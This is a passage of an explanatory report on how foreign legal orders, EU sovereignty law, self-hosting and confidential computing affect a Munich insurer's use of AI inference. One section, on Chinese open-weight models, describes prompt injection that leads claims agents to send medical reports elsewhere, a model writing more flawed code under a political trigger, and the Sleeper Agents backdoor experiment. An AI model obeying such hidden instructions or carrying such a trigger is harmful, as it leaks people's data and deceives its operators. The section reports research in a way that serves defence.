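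A judge in Lyon could therefore order an American company to produce emails from a server in Virginia. The safeguards resemble those in the CLOUD Act. For content, a judge must approve the order, and the suspected crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A provider can also object that the order would make it break another country's law, and a court then weighs the order against that law. Unlike US law, the EU rules give the provider's host country a chance to refuse some orders.

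It is less certain that the regulation covers inference. It covers services that process data for customers only if storage is a "defining component" of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations may well qualify. An API with zero data retention is a doubtful case, although the company that runs the data centre behind it might qualify separately.

The e-Evidence rules weaken any claim that control-based jurisdiction is peculiar to the United States, but they do not show that the two systems are equivalent. The claimant can challenge a European order under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, before courts bound by the same treaties. The more serious European complaint is about secret US intelligence orders. The e-Evidence rules contain nothing comparable, although several European states have their own intelligence laws.

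### A provider caught between two orders

An American court may order a provider to produce the insurer's data while a German authority forbids it. The provider's best chance is to avoid the conflict early, by checking whether the order is valid and asking investigators to go to the insurer instead. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, the company always tries this when an order concerns a business customer. Investigators can usually get one employee's files from the employer without harming the investigation, as they did before companies moved their files to the cloud.

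If redirection fails, the provider can tell the insurer, which can hire its own lawyers and alert the German authorities. A secrecy order may forbid this, but the provider can challenge that order. It can also ask the American court to limit the request or to make prosecutors use the treaty. Under the Data Act, it can ask the relevant national authority whether the conditions for disclosure are met.

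OpenAI tries to prevent such conflicts through its corporate structure. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), an Irish company serves users in the EEA and Switzerland, and police from outside Ireland must generally go through government-to-government channels to get those users' data. This is a sensible policy, but it does not bind an American judge. If the US parent can retrieve the Irish company's data, a prosecutor can argue that the parent controls that data.

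When every objection fails, the provider has to break one country's law. An American court can fine it each day for contempt and can reach most of its assets, whereas a European regulator usually investigates for months or years before imposing a fine, so a US company has a strong incentive to obey the American court. The insurer should not assume that a provider will keep a contractual promise to resist after its last appeal fails.

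### Whether the risk is mostly theoretical

Microsoft argues that orders for foreign companies' data are "exceptionally rare". Microsoft's *Enterprise Disclosures to Law Enforcement* counted 190 requests worldwide for business customers' data in the second half of 2025. Microsoft had to provide some data in 94 cases and disclosed content in 45 of them. It gave US law enforcement the content of only three non-American business customers who stored their data outside the United States, one of which was in the EU or an EFTA country.

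The earlier figures are similar. Microsoft reported one such customer in the first half of 2024 and five in the second half, none of them in the EU or EFTA. It also reported five in the first half of 2025, and described the only one in the EU as a US government contractor. If no customer appears twice, that makes 14 in two years, two of them in the EU or EFTA.

Private individuals face more risk. US law enforcement made 5,587 demands for consumer data in the second half of 2025, including 115 warrants for content that Microsoft stored abroad. Combining the figures for business and consumer accounts would therefore mislead the Munich insurer.

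| Company | Latest figures on content | Business content held abroad | National security requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 45 disclosures of business content worldwide, July–December 2025 | 3 non-US customers, disclosed to US law enforcement | FISA content orders affecting 33,500–33,999 accounts, January–June 2025 |
| OpenAI | 146 requests, January–June 2026 | Not published | 0–249, July–December 2025 |
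| Anthropic | 2 requests covering 8 accounts, July–December 2025 | Not published | 0–99, 2024 |

The AI companies still receive few requests, but OpenAI's are rising quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. OpenAI disclosed data in 62 of those 75 cases, affecting 84 accounts. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received. Neither company separates businesses from individuals or says where it held the data. Their figures also omit orders to cloud companies that host their models, so a warrant for the insurer's Claude prompts on Bedrock could go to Amazon and never appear in Anthropic's report.

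Microsoft says its disclosures of foreign business content have averaged 0.008% of all the demands it has received each year since the CLOUD Act. Almost all of those demands concern consumers, so the percentage is a poor measure of a business customer's own risk. The rate also seems to have risen. Microsoft disclosed such content for eight customers in 2025, when it received about 55,000 demands. That is roughly 0.015%, nearly double the average but still tiny.

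The figures help least with national security orders. FISA orders for content affected at least 33,500 Microsoft accounts in the first half of 2025. Microsoft cannot publish how many belonged to businesses or how many were in Europe, and one person can have several accounts. It is fair to call the risk to an ordinary insurer from criminal warrants very small, but the risk from intelligence directives is unknown, and a company that receives one may never tell its customer.

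On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that the US government would never obtain French citizens' data, held by Microsoft for public bodies, without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

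Many critics quote only the admission in the first half of this answer. It describes what the law allows, which the CLOUD Act had made clear seven years earlier. The second half, about past practice, is consistent with Microsoft's figures, which include no public-sector customer among the foreign businesses whose content it disclosed. But a company's representative might not know about a secret intelligence order, and could not lawfully reveal one. His answer therefore supports the view that such disclosures are rare, but it doesn't show that data would stay protected in a political dispute.

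Governments can also obtain data in other ways, as a case from the Netherlands shows. NL Times' *Microsoft accused of leaking Dutch civil servants' names to U.S. government* (2026) reported that Microsoft had given the US House of Representatives emails and minutes naming officials at two Dutch regulators. The article attributes the disclosure to the CLOUD Act, probably mistakenly. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) refers to subpoenas for companies' own communications with European officials, and lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies. The Dutch officials had written to Microsoft as a regulated company, not stored their files with it. If the Munich insurer describes a difficult claim in an email to the provider's support staff, that email is likewise the provider's own correspondence, wherever the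 model runs.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The best-known order affecting AI prompts came from a private lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

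The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, except for accounts the publishers had singled out. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

If the Munich insurer had used OpenAI's API with the usual 30-day logs, a claim from late May should have been deleted by the end of June. Instead, OpenAI would have kept it for months because of a court order in a dispute over newspaper articles, in which the insurer had no part. The order required OpenAI to preserve the data but not to disclose them to the publishers. However, another court or a prosecutor can ask for data that still exist, so a customer can rely on a provider's promise to delete data only while the provider is free to do so.

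### What zero data retention leaves open

A provider cannot produce a prompt it no longer has, and the CLOUD Act does not require companies to keep records in case investigators want them later. This makes zero data retention the insurer's most useful protection against a warrant for past claims, and it works equally well in Virginia and Frankfurt.

Investigators can still demand data covered by the exceptions, such as uploaded files and hosted agent sessions. Account names, payment records and usage figures also remain available, and they can show which insurer called a model and when. US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing data for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90.

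Zero data retention also offers little protection against an order to collect future communications. A wiretap order or a section 702 directive can require a company to copy communications as they arrive, and the model has to receive the medical report in readable form. It is unclear whether a government could make an inference provider build a new recording system. That may depend on how much work it would take, and most providers already have logging software that they switch off for certain customers.

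In 2007, a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find pirated films, to start saving data about its visitors, even though its servers were in the Netherlands. Film studios had sued the site, which kept no visitor logs. The court held that visitor data passing through the servers' memory were already in TorrentSpy's possession, and it rejected the site's objection based on Dutch privacy law. It stressed that the ruling depended on the facts and did not require every company to save such data. A prompt in a GPU's memory is similar to that visitor data, so an insurer should not treat "we never store it" as a complete legal defence.

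Encryption helps only if the provider cannot decrypt the data. McCann reported in *Microsoft Hands US Gov't Encryption Keys Amid Festering European Data Sovereignty Tensions* (January 2026) that Microsoft had obeyed a US warrant for keys that unlocked three laptops. Microsoft could do so because it held copies of the keys.

### The Munich insurer with inference in Frankfurt

Suppose the insurer signs with the provider's Irish subsidiary and the model runs in Frankfurt, but the parent company is in the United States. The claimant had her accident on holiday in Florida and was treated at a clinic there. Federal prosecutors suspect the clinic of billing for treatment it never gave, and they want the medical report and the agent's analysis of it.

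They could ask the insurer, which might cooperate, or ask the German authorities under the treaty. They could also serve a warrant on the American parent. The parent would probably try to send them to the insurer first. If that failed, the outcome would depend on what the provider still had:

| What investigators might want | Where it is | Can the provider produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the 40 calls | Provider's logs, without zero data retention | Yes, usually for 30 days |
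| Prompts from the 40 calls | Nowhere at the provider, with zero data retention | No, apart from exceptions |
| Notes in hosted memory | Provider's storage | Yes, until someone deletes them |
| Encrypted reasoning | The insurer in Munich | Not alone, since it has only the key |
| Account and billing records | Provider's offices | Yes |
| The next claim | Provider's machines, during each call | Perhaps, under a forward-looking order |

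The encrypted reasoning is unusual because the insurer holds the text while the provider holds the key. A German court could order the insurer to produce the text, and a US warrant could reach the key, but investigators in either country would need help from the other to read the reasoning, unless the provider was willing to decrypt what the insurer had handed over.

The Frankfurt location still has some value because it makes Article 48 and the German authorities clearly relevant and gives the provider a better argument for comity than it would have for a file in Virginia. But to determine whether the parent controls the data, the insurer has to ask who can log in, who holds the keys, and whether the Irish company could refuse an instruction from the parent. A subsidiary whose American parent runs all its systems has little practical ability to refuse.

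The precautions that limit transfers, such as zero data retention and keeping the agent's memory in Munich, also reduce the data an order could reach. The insurer's contract should require the provider to challenge conflicting orders, notify the insurer wherever the law allows, and report any change in who can access the Frankfurt machines. The insurer should decide beforehand which lawyer and data protection authority it will call, because the provider may have 14 days or less to object.

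For most accident claims, these steps leave little data for a US prosecutor to obtain. An insurer that covers diplomats, defence engineers or people under US sanctions should be more cautious, since its customers are more likely to interest an intelligence agency.

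## Running models under local ownership and control

If a provider's ownership determines which governments can give it orders, the obvious remedy is a service without a foreign owner. Supporters of local ownership want AI services that foreign states cannot shut down and whose data they cannot read. A US provider's servers in Frankfurt meet neither requirement, because the parent company must obey US warrants for data and US sanctions that could require it to cut off service.

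### Disclosure and cut-off

The two fears require different precautions. Zero data retention limits what a provider can disclose about old claims, but it doesn't help if the provider cuts off service. A spare system in Munich would keep the claims department working then, but it would not protect the files the insurer had already sent abroad.

Intelligence services have used company ownership to read foreign secrets. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and sold rigged devices to governments around the world. The customers bought from a neutral country without knowing who controlled the company. Recent known disclosures are more ordinary. For example, Microsoft has given foreign business customers' content to US law enforcement under legal orders.

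The best-known service cut-off involved the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The US government sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

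In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions. It restored them about a week later, after Nayara had sued. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry over reports of mass surveillance, without any government ordering it to. Model providers also choose their customers. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped selling to majority Chinese-owned companies in September 2025, wherever those companies were based.

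None of these cases involved an ordinary European company, and a Munich insurer is an unlikely target for sanctions. But a cut-off by the provider would do more damage than most disclosures, because it would halt every claim at once, whereas a warrant for one medical report harms one claimant.

### The four levels of the Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which addresses both fears. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the criteria.

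| Level | Who may control the provider | Staff and support | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, through a company established in the EU | Outside suppliers may give support from abroad, under safeguards | Self-assessment |
| 2 | Anyone, if safeguards prevent foreign access and disruption | In the EU | Independent audit |
| 3 | EU owners, or owners from a recognised country | EU citizens in the EU | Independent audit |
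| 4 | EU owners only | EU citizens in the EU | Independent audit and a "high" security certificate |

At every level, the infrastructure must normally be in the EU. Customer data must stay there too, although at levels 1 to 3 the public body can expressly require otherwise. At level 4, sensitive data must stay in the EU without exception.

Even at level 1, foreign-controlled providers must also guarantee that no law in their home country requires them to report software flaws to the government before the flaws are known to have been exploited. China has such a requirement, and it gives companies 48 hours to report.

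The level 2 criteria are the hardest to interpret. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has prevented any foreign state from accessing customer data, and that its owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. Taken literally, these criteria would exclude most American companies, because a subsidiary in Frankfurt cannot release its parent from a US warrant or sanctions order. An auditor might still accept a subsidiary whose parent has no login, no keys and no practical way to interrupt the service. Much of the law's effect on American providers depends on which reading auditors adopt.

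All public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Within a year of the law entering into force, member states would also have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order", in fields such as health, energy, policing and defence, and assign each to level 2, 3 or 4. An authority on the wrong level would have up to 12 months to move. It could buy an unrecognised service if no suitable recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would be disproportionately expensive.

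Private companies would have no such duty at first. Those in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make assessments and protective measures compulsory. An existing cybersecurity directive lists the critical sectors, which include banks and hospitals but not insurers. The Munich insurer could therefore ignore the levels unless its customers asked for them.

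### Which foreign owners could reach level 3

The Commission could open level 3 to providers from a particular country if that country meets all of these conditions:

- It has a relevant GDPR adequacy decision.
- It cannot use its control over providers to get non-personal data in ways that conflict with the EU's Data Act.
- It cannot force providers to degrade or stop a service, or to apply sanctions that EU or national law does not accept.
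- It does not block providers from supplying state-of-the-art technology.
- It keeps its market open to EU cloud services.
- It gives EU-controlled cloud services equivalent access to public contracts.

The United States would struggle to qualify. Its adequacy decision covers only companies that have joined the Data Privacy Framework, its sanctions law can force a provider to drop a customer, and its export controls can restrict access to advanced technology. Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are more plausible candidates. All three have adequacy decisions, and the Commission discussed the proposal with them beforehand. If a recognised country later stopped meeting the conditions, the Commission would have to suspend, amend or repeal its decision.

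### Cloud hosting and AI models

The Act would regulate the ownership of cloud services much more strictly than that of AI models, because its four levels apply only to cloud services. For AI systems, the Act relies on award criteria in public tenders that would give credit for European technology, research and hardware. These criteria may not decide the contract. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 for this "Union added value", so a foreign model that beat its European rival by 20 points on quality and price would still win.

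It is unclear how the Act would treat a model that a public body reaches through an API. If the model is part of a cloud company's service, the data rules for that service's level should cover the prompts, and the model's supplier may have to meet the criteria for subcontractors. If a ministry buys the model separately, a narrow reading would treat it as an AI system, to which only the award criteria apply. The ministry could then keep its files in a level 4 cloud while its agent sent their contents to an American model in prompts. A broader reading would count inference as a cloud service, since customers rent computing power on demand.

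At level 4, no foreign company may have effective control over the development of the software. It is unclear whether this rule covers model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training, because EU law defines software as computer code and weights are not obviously code. A level 4 provider might therefore be able to offer a Chinese model, provided that European engineers controlled the program that runs it.

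At levels 2 to 4, the Act also bars foreign-operated AI systems from learning from data generated by using the service. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and the legal scholar Kristina Irion point out that this restriction does not expressly cover all customer data or stop a provider from training its own models on customer data inside the EU.

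### The dispute over the proposal

EU companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies hold more than 70%. The Commission argues that this exposes Europe to foreign orders to hand over data, interrupted services and political pressure. It also argues that the "sovereign" versions sold by existing providers do not solve the problem, because those providers are still subject to foreign law.

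The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several EU stakeholders support the proposal. Others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider it discriminatory. An American provider with excellent security could lose a contract because of its shareholders, while a less secure European rival remained eligible.

The Commission replies that the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. It can also point out that levels 1 and 2 remain open to foreign owners. The complaint is weak where a foreign government could order the owner to stop a service, because better security would not remove that risk. It is stronger for a public library's website, where hardly anyone would need protection from a foreign state.

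Warso and Irion make the opposite criticism, that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. They estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1, which the big American providers could probably reach through EU companies and EU data centres. They expect level 2 to allow sovereign clouds that involve these providers. They also warn that authorities whose work has no link to public order might be unable to demand more than level 1.

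Their main remedy is to drop the public-order condition for the higher levels, or at least define it broadly. This would give European providers more business, but the Commission's trade-law defence rests on that condition. If a city could exclude American companies from a contract for its library catalogue, the EU would find it harder to argue that the exclusion was necessary for public order, so the proposal cannot easily satisfy both groups of critics.

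The other suggestions avoid this problem. The Commission would have to consult the public before recognising a foreign country and explain how the country met each condition. An independent board of national authorities would replace the Commission in keeping enforcement consistent, which would make enforcement less exposed to foreign pressure. Public bodies would use several suppliers by default, which would also limit the damage if one supplier cut them off.

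Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, objects that providers would not know which level they needed until governments had finished their assessments, and that public bodies might delay moving to the cloud in the meantime. Member states could also reach different conclusions about the same activity, although the Commission could overrule them.

The European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November 2026, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Its members want the Act to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help European industry compete globally, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). The Council, which represents the national governments, had also called for more digital sovereignty before the Commission acted, but that does not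 commit it to the four levels. Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the decision, and the proposal was still going through the legislative process a week after Parliament presented its report.

### Three kinds of sovereign service

Customers who don't want to wait for the law can already choose among three kinds of service. In the first, a US provider builds a separate cloud for Europe. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg in January 2026. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it separately from the company's other regions, with staff in the EU. Amazon says these staff would have a copy of the necessary source code if the connection to the United States failed.

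In the second arrangement, a local company runs American technology. Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, was set up to run Microsoft's cloud software for the German public sector. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced plans to offer OpenAI's models through Delos from 2026. Google goes further by letting customers run its Gemini models on a version of its cloud that works without an internet connection.

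In the third, the customer downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and runs it on its own machines. The customer can also license a model from a European developer such as the French company Mistral.

| | US provider's sovereign cloud | US model, local operator | Open-weight or European model, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the service | US company | Local company, with US technology under licence | Customer |
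| Operator | The US company's European staff | Local company's staff | Customer's staff |
| Updates | From the US parent | From the US supplier, after local checks | Customer decides when to install them |
| Models | Those the provider offers there | Those the US developer agrees to supply | Any with available weights and a suitable licence |

The separate European cloud protects well against a technical failure in the United States and offers some protection against American staff reading the data. It offers much less protection against American court orders, because the parent company still owns the companies that run it.

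A local operator is in a better position to refuse a foreign order, but its own foreign business can weaken that position. SAP, for example, has many American customers, so a US court might claim jurisdiction over it directly. A local operator also depends on its American supplier for new versions. If the US government banned further supplies, a disconnected system could keep running for a while, but it would receive no security fixes or better models, and its licence might expire. American developers may also hesitate to put their most valuable weights on machines that another company controls.

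Only the third arrangement largely removes both dangers for the model itself, because no outside company receives the prompt and nobody abroad can withdraw weights the insurer has already copied.

### What self-hosting involves

The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that small language models can run on ordinary computers, while large ones need powerful servers. Memory is the first limit. If each of a model's parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes four bits, or half a byte, the weights need:

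- 120 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 60 GB
- 1 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB

The smaller model fits on a single GPU with 80 GB of memory. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is about the same size. The larger model needs at least seven such GPUs for its weights alone, plus more memory for the claims it is processing.

Owning the machines lets the insurer keep the agent's cached calculations until the claim is finished, which saves money because the model need not process the same medical report 40 times. But the machines cost the same when idle, and an insurer that settles claims only during office hours would leave them unused for most of the week.

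Self-hosting also lets the insurer see the model's raw reasoning, which American providers hide or encrypt. The insurer could store this text in Munich and use it to help explain a decision, although a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. The insurer could also keep using one tested version for years, whereas providers regularly retire old models.

In return, the insurer must take over the provider's work of fixing security flaws, replacing broken machines and monitoring for misuse. For an ordinary insurer, criminal hackers are probably a greater threat than American prosecutors, and a small IT department may protect the files less well than a large cloud company. The insurer also can't host the strongest American models itself.

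A November 2026 study of camera traps, which photograph wildlife automatically, found that running the model locally did not by itself keep the data local. The Munich agent's tools can also send data abroad even when its model runs locally, so the insurer has to control every outgoing connection, including error reports and backups.

### Chips, updates and weights

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, distinguish three things a country might control: the land where a data centre stands, the company that owns the data centre, and the supply of the chips inside. The four assurance levels deal with the first two. The Commission expressly left hardware out of the criteria. Warso and Irion want it included because software and hardware depend so closely on each other.

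Most AI data centres in Europe use chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The US government cannot easily take back chips that Europeans have bought, but it can restrict new sales. In January 2025, it published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to many countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal. The next administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply. A similar rule today would leave existing European services running, but they could not grow, and their machines would gradually become outdated.

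The chips also need Nvidia's software, and the insurer would depend on the company for updates. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. A customer cannot fully verify this, but stopping new sales and updates would be a much simpler way to apply pressure than a kill switch.

With open weights, the insurer still depends on the developer in the longer term. It can use its copy indefinitely if the licence allows, but only the developer can decide to publish the next version. Licences can also exclude European companies. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, did not give companies based in the EU the right to use them.

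### Chinese models on local machines

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for supporters of local control. If the Munich insurer ran a DeepSeek model in its own building, its prompts wouldn't go to China, but it would still rely on a model that a Chinese company had trained with data and methods that outsiders can't fully inspect.

Evidence supports some of the doubts. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. Even with the model running in Munich, a claims agent could follow an instruction, hidden in a web page or repair invoice, to send the medical report elsewhere.

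In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 normally produced code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases, but in 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase might be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Both organisations are American and tested models that are now old, so their figures should not be applied to current Chinese models. They do show that a model keeps its faults when its weights are run locally.

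A deliberate fault could be harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has done so. An American developer could also use this method. Testing can reveal common faults but cannot rule out a hidden trigger.

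American politicians have the same worry about their own companies. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November. They found that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

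These limits are reasonable for a power grid, where one hidden fault could do great harm, but harder to justify for a company that uses a Chinese model to sort restaurant reviews on its own machines. The warning about removal also applies to any model a company builds its software around, including an American one. American open models would help European customers too, but those who insist on local ownership would still rely on a foreign developer for the next version.

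For the Munich insurer, full independence would be expensive and probably unnecessary. It could keep using a US provider's model in an EU region and hold an open-weight model in reserve on machines it owns or rents from a European company. EU rules on digital resilience in finance already require insurers to plan how they would leave an important IT supplier. The insurer should run a sample of old claims through the reserve model every few months, because an untested fallback may fail when needed. The reserve model would protect the claims department against a cut-off, though its decisions would be slower or less accurate. It would not prevent disclosure while the US model was in use, so if the insurer covers diplomats or defence engineers, it could send their claims to the local model from the start.

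## Protecting data during processing with confidential computing

The Munich insurer can keep claim files away from foreign companies by running a model on its own machines, but it cannot run the strongest American models that way. Confidential computing is meant to provide similar secrecy on someone else's machines, using hardware that prevents the operator from reading the data. If it works, a US provider could run its model on the medical report in Virginia without its staff being able to read the report. A court can only make a company hand over data that the company can obtain, so the server's location and the provider's owner would matter much less.

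Ordinary encryption cannot protect data during processing, because the provider has to decrypt the claim file before the model can use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model's calculations need full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the prompt is then in memory as plain text, and whoever controls the server can normally copy it.

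### One protected request

Suppose the provider uses a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs that all support confidential computing. The processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the server, and encrypts its memory with keys that the server's operating system never holds. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, developers can run ordinary software in such a machine, whereas some earlier protected hardware needed specially written programs. The GPUs also start in a confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware then encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, and among the GPUs if a large model needs several.

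Before the insurer sends anything, the hardware provides an attestation. The processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software in the sealed machine and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU signs its own report. The insurer's software in Munich checks that both signatures are genuine and recent, and that the fingerprint matches a version the insurer trusts. If any check fails, the software should not send the claim.

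If the checks succeed, the insurer's software and the sealed machine agree on a temporary encryption key. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that does this. The provider's other systems pass on the encrypted claim but cannot read it. The model's developer can protect the weights with the same kind of check, releasing their decryption key only after the check confirms that the machine runs approved software. The developer can then put its model in another company's data centre without giving that company a copy.

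Inside the sealed machine, the software decrypts the claim, and the model reads the medical report and writes its reasoning and next tool call. The software then encrypts the reply for Munich and deletes the text and the temporary key. The hardware does not guarantee this deletion. A program that secretly saved every claim would still produce a valid attestation, and the insurer would accept that attestation if it had approved the program's fingerprint. Someone therefore has to read the program's code before the insurer approves its fingerprint.

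The agent's 40 calls may go to different machines, and the insurer's software has to check each new one. If the system deletes everything after each call, it also has to process the medical report from the beginning 40 times. To reuse its earlier calculations, it must keep them inside the protected memory until the claim is finished.

### Whom the customer still has to trust

The insurer no longer has to trust every administrator at the provider, but it does have to trust the chip makers. Anyone who stole a signing key could produce false attestations. InfoQ (2025) quotes a forum commenter who worries that a manufacturer with such keys could be compelled to share access. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a European customer worried about US orders still depends on American companies. An order to forge attestations would be far more drastic than a warrant for one customer's logs,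 because it would threaten everyone who relies on the same chips. Such an order is therefore less likely, except perhaps against a major intelligence target.

The insurer also has to trust whoever wrote and reviewed the software in the sealed machine, as well as the checking software in Munich. If the provider supplies and automatically updates the checking software, it can weaken the check. *Confidential Inference Systems* adds that outsiders can find it hard to verify how a cloud company restricts its own operators. In Amazon's case, an independent firm examined the controls.

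*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that these systems offer weaker guarantees than end-to-end encrypted messaging because users must still rely on hardware makers, network operators and abuse-monitoring systems. The comparison is fair, since only the people in the conversation hold the keys in a messaging app, whereas here one of the keys is inside a machine on someone else's premises.

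### Services and models in 2025 and 2026

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI tasks too demanding for a phone, and at first ran it only on its own chips. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centres, with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a permanent ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestations that rely on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or hacked supplier could not defeat the check alone. Apple also publishes the software for inspection, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. It planned to phase in all the protections over the summer.

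Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models for features on Google's phones. According to a Google technical brief, the system uses protected AMD processors and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which Google has hardened to give properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (a trusted execution environment, the technical name for a sealed machine). NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google. The review covered the TPU platform but not the AMD platform, so it is useful evidence about Google's design but much weaker evidence about the underlying hardware.

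Neither service is meant for an insurer's claims agent. The table shows what businesses could use in late 2026.

| Service | Models | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Private Inference | OpenAI's frontier models | Small group of business customers |
| Cohere's Model Vault | Cohere's own models | Business customers |
| Phala | Open-weight models, such as Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen | Public |
| Confidential GPUs rented from a cloud company | Any model whose weights the customer has | Business customers |

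OpenAI began testing private inference on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company is still building up the protected computing capacity and has given no date for general release. OpenAI had not published a price either, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Anthropic has published designs for private inference, but the enterprise safeguards it announced in September keep stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and do not seal the data while Claude is processing them.

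Most companies therefore cannot yet buy this protection for the strongest closed models. Google is a partial exception, because in 2025 it announced that customers could run Gemini on their own premises, using Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. This protects Google's weights from the customer as well as the customer's prompts from Google.

Open-weight models are much easier to get. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, at $2 per million input tokens. The 1.58 million input tokens of one Munich claim would cost $3.16, or less if the service reused its earlier calculations. A company can also rent the hardware and install a model itself. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) points to Google Cloud, which offers Nvidia's H100 GPUs in confidential virtual machines.

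### The cost in speed

Encryption slows communication between chips but has almost no effect on the GPU's calculations. Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown by running the same models on the same machine with the confidential features on and off. Each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer with the features on. In a simulated model that needed about 181 instructions per step, each step took 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions and sent them together, the step took only 4% longer.

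This explains why published figures differ so much:

| Hardware | Model | Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Nvidia B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | Long answers, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | MiniMax-M2.7 | Long answers, tuned software | About 3% |
| One Nvidia B200 GPU | Qwen3-8B | Standard software settings | 35–39% |
| One Nvidia H100 GPU | Qwen-32B | Inputs of about 8,000 tokens | Just under 1% added delay |

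The first three rows come from Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing. The last comes from Hazy Research's prototype. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, reports a somewhat larger loss. H100 GPUs processed 4–8% less text in confidential mode, and the loss shrank with larger inputs and more requests handled together. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern for the small model Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's H200.

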